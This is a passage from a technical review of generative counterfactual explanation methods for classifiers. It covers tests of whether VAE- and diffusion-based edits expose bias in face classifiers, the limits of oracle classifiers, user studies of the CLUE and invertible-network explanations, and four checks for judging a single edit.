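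With ECCCo as the search method, this brought the edits about 10% closer to real target-class examples on three of four real tabular datasets and 6% closer on MNIST. It had no clear effect on the fourth tabular dataset. On a second measure, which compares whole sets of edits and real digits, the estimate for MNIST was a 70% deterioration, but the standard error of 218 percentage points is too large to tell whether the edits got better or worse. Robustness to adversarial attacks improved much more consistently.

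When REVISE supplied the edits, the gains from training were smaller and more variable, and plausibility sometimes fell. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that a classifier can't learn much from edits that depend largely on a VAE, which fits the objection. Another explanation is that REVISE's edits already resemble real examples, so the two energies in the training term will often be similar and the classifier has little to correct.

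### Do the edits find real faults?

If using a VAE obscured everything important about a classifier, the edits found for a biased classifier would look the same as those found for a less biased one. Joshi and colleagues tested this in the *xGEMs* paper with two classifiers that label hair as black or blond. They trained the first on all the CelebA faces with either hair colour, and the second only on black-haired men and blond women. They searched for edits that changed the hair label and counted how often the apparent gender changed too.

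| Original face | Gender changed, ordinary training data | Gender changed, biased training data |
|---|---|---|
| Black-haired men | 45.5% | 77.2% |
| Black-haired women | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Blond men | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Blond women | 4.8% | 50.2% |
| All | 17.0% | 43.2% |

Both searches used the same generative model, so the difference between the columns must come from the classifiers. The difference also appears where we would expect from the bias. The biased network was trained on no images of blond men or black-haired women, so the easiest way to get a black-haired man classified as blond may be to make him look like a woman. A black-haired woman already has the gender that the network associates with blond hair, and her apparent gender almost never changes.

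The left column is harder to interpret because blond men are rare in CelebA, so both the ordinary classifier and the VAE could have learned to associate blond hair with women. Either association could explain why nearly half the black-haired men changed gender. A third classifier, trained on equal numbers of men and women with each hair colour, would help separate the two explanations.

Rodríguez and colleagues included such a control in their tests of DiVE. They trained one smile classifier on faces in which the men smile and the women don't, and another on faces without this bias. They also estimated each classifier's actual bias, which gives a ground truth for the share of edits that should change the apparent gender.

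| Classifier and edit | Progressive Exaggeration | xGEM+ | DiVE | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, adding a smile | 12% | 29% | 22% | 75% |
| Biased, removing a smile | 35% | 33% | 36% | 67% |
| Unbiased, adding a smile | 7% | 13% | 10% | 4% |
| Unbiased, removing a smile | 8% | 15% | 7% | 0% |

Even the best estimates of the biased classifier's bias are too low, at 29% where the true figure is 75% and 36% where it is 67%. All three methods also indicate some bias where there is almost none, probably because their generators change gender along with the smile. The edits do show the direction of the bias. When DiVE added a smile to change the biased classifier's decision, 89% of the resulting faces looked male, compared with 42% for the unbiased classifier.

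The way the search works can explain the low estimates. A classifier that responds to both smiles and gender will change its label if either changes enough, and the search stops as soon as the label changes. If adding a smile takes a smaller edit than changing gender, gender stays the same and the edit doesn't show the bias. A low rate of gender changes is therefore poor evidence that a classifier is fair, although a rate much higher than in a control is good evidence of bias.

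Rodríguez and colleagues also trained DiVE's VAE on some letters of the alphabet and used it to edit others, for a classifier whose training data linked each letter to particular fonts. The edits still exposed the classifier's mistakes, even though the VAE hadn't been trained on those letters. This suggests that a generator doesn't have to reproduce the classifier's training set, as long as it can draw the features involved, which here were the fonts.

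### A planted fault and a second model

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) planted an easily visible fault in a classifier by training it on CelebA faces with a mark like a copyright tag in the corner, added so that it correlated with smiling. They tested whether each successful edit also changed the label assigned by a copy, which they had trained from different starting weights to imitate the classifier. The copy should share the classifier's reliance on the tag but not the accidental weaknesses of the classifier's weights.

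They also measured whether the edits helped repair the classifier. A simulated user, a program given the correct answers, inspected the edits and proposed corrections to the training data. The last column shows the share of the classifier's error on faces without the planted correlation that retraining removed. All four methods use diffusion models, and SCE is the one Bender and colleagues propose.

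| Method | Label changed | Change carried over to the copy | Error removed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |

DiME had high validity, but only about one in eight of its label changes carried over to the copy, and its edits were almost useless for repair. All the methods used a generative model to keep the images realistic, so realism alone did not make the edits informative.

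In another experiment from the same paper, the generator made the edits more faithful because it suppressed changes that exploited one network's weights. Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model from SCE and tested it on simple synthetic images of a square on a background. The share of label changes that carried over fell from 96% to 41%, and the error removed by retraining fell from 93% to 33%. But these images vary in only four ways, all easy to draw, so the test doesn't show what happens when the generator misses a feature.

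*Looking in the mirror* (2025) searches the classifier's own features instead of a separate latent space, and these features should include anything the classifier relies on. But a person still needs to see the result as an image, and the model that turns features back into pixels can also lose or add details.

### What an oracle can miss

The hair-colour and smile tests both need a separate classifier, called an oracle, to classify the gender of thousands of edited faces. Like the lipstick predictor described earlier, an oracle could rely on hair colour. Joshi and colleagues therefore adjusted theirs until its error rates were the same for black-haired and blond people. To make the rates equal, they accepted a rise in one kind of error on black-haired faces, from 0.2% to 1.8%. The rate on blond faces stayed at 1.8%.

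Equal error rates on photographs don't guarantee equal error rates on edits. An edited face may be blurred or have features that never occur together in a photograph, and the oracle has no labelled examples of such faces to learn from. Rodríguez and colleagues' oracle identified gender perfectly on CelebA, but that was also measured on real faces. Having people label a random sample of the edits would show how far to trust the oracle on them.

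An oracle also measures only the attributes its designers chose. The biased hair classifier often changed its label when the search altered the background more than the hair. A gender oracle can't detect this, but Joshi and colleagues noticed it by looking at the images.

### A test with a known distribution

Antorán and colleagues evaluated CLUE on artificial data so they could calculate the true uncertainty of every edited input. They trained a large VAE on real images and their labels, then sampled an artificial dataset from it. They used this dataset to train a new classifier and the smaller VAE that CLUE searches. After CLUE had edited the inputs that the classifier was uncertain about, they used the large VAE to calculate how ambiguous each edited input really was. If an edit only exploits a weakness in the classifier, the classifier becomes more certain but the true ambiguity stays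 the same.

A single score, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), combined the reduction in uncertainty with the size of the edit. On artificial MNIST digits, CLUE scored 0.27 for ambiguity in the data, compared with 0.50 for U-FIDO, which replaces parts of an image using a different generative model, and 0.68 for a single gradient step on the pixels. On several tabular datasets with few inputs, U-FIDO did better than CLUE.

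A VAE-based method might have an advantage on data generated by a VAE. Antorán and colleagues reply that U-FIDO would share this advantage, and that they got similar results on real data, where they could measure only the classifier's own uncertainty. But their reply doesn't address the scan example. If the large VAE can't generate the grain, the artificial data contain no grain and no classifier trained on them can rely on it, so the test can't detect the failure that the objection describes.

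The test also gives higher scores to edits that agree with the true distribution. An edit that correctly shows that a classifier relies on an irrelevant detail would score badly, because changing that detail doesn't make the image less ambiguous. In Altmeyer and colleagues' terms, the test measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

### Can people use the edits?

In the CLUE user study, students used one uncertain and one certain record to predict whether a model would be certain about a third. Four groups of ten each answered 18 questions, and the groups differed only in where the certain record came from.

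| Source of the certain record | All questions | Model was certain | Model was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% | 71% | 96% |
| Chosen by a person | 62% | 38% | 93% |
| Random real record | 62% | 31% | 100% |
| Single gradient step | 53% | 21% | 93% |

Without CLUE, the students mostly answered "uncertain", which was right whenever the model was uncertain. Nearly all of CLUE's advantage therefore comes from questions where the model was certain. The p-values are extremely small, but the statistical test treats each student's 18 answers as independent, which Antorán and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong.

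They also ran a small study with images. They removed sevens with a crossbar and fours with a closed top from the MNIST training set, which left the classifier uncertain about such digits. Five students who saw labelled examples predicted its uncertainty about new digits with 67% accuracy. Five others, who also saw CLUE's edits of the uncertain examples, reached 88%. The result is encouraging, but each student answered only ten questions, which gives about 50 answers per group.

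A larger study, *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), found less benefit. It used synthetic pictures of two kinds of block animal that differ in the position of their legs, and made colour and block shape partly predictive too. The classifier was an invertible network, so running it backwards turned an edited feature vector into an image. This required no separate generator, so the objection about the VAE doesn't apply. Of 240 participants, 192 gave usable answers about which of five attributes mattered to the classifier.

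| Attribute | Counterfactual images | Grid of ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 100% | 86% |
| Colour | 82% | 59% |
| Block shape | 90% | 93% |
| Posture | 71% | 70% |
| Background | 79% | 96% |
| All five | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The grid sorted 50 images by the classifier's score. The overall difference was not statistically significant, but people who saw counterfactuals identified the legs and colour more reliably. They did worse on the background, which had little consistent effect on the classifier. The edits changed the background's colour very slightly, by about a fifteenth as much as they changed the legs. Of the 21 people who mentioned this change, 12 decided that the background mattered. Small irrelevant changes can make an edit misleading even when it comes directly from the classifier.

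Two more recent medical studies gave experts different tasks. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, seven ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick the generated retinal image out of a set of three, which tests how realistic the generated images look. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, three pathologists marked the tissue features they saw in original and edited images. Their marks show what an edit changes in terms a doctor understands, but a generator can change features that the classifier ignores. Neither task tested whether the experts could predict how the classifier would respond to a new image. Participants in CLUE's image study did make such predictions, but only about whether the classifier would be certain.

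### Checks for a single edit

Someone who has one edit and wants to know whether it explains the classifier can run four checks:

1. Compare the edit with the plain reconstruction. If reconstruction alone changes the classifier's target probability, the VAE has probably removed or added something that the classifier uses.
2. Ask a second classifier, and preferably two. One should be a copy that imitates the original, and the other should come from different training data. If the copy keeps the old label, the edit probably exploits a quirk of the original's weights. If the copy changes its label and the independent classifier doesn't, the edit may have exposed a bias.
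3. Repeat the search from other starting codes. Antorán and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the input's code and run CLUE several times. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends a varied set of edits for each image, ideally with one concept changed in each. A feature that appears in only one of ten runs may still matter, because the others may have found a shorter route.
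4. Swap the generator and keep the classifier. If makeup changes with one generator and not with another, the first generator probably added it. Agreement is weaker evidence, since two VAEs can both lose the same grain. A generator that preserves fine texture is therefore a better second choice than another VAE of the same size.
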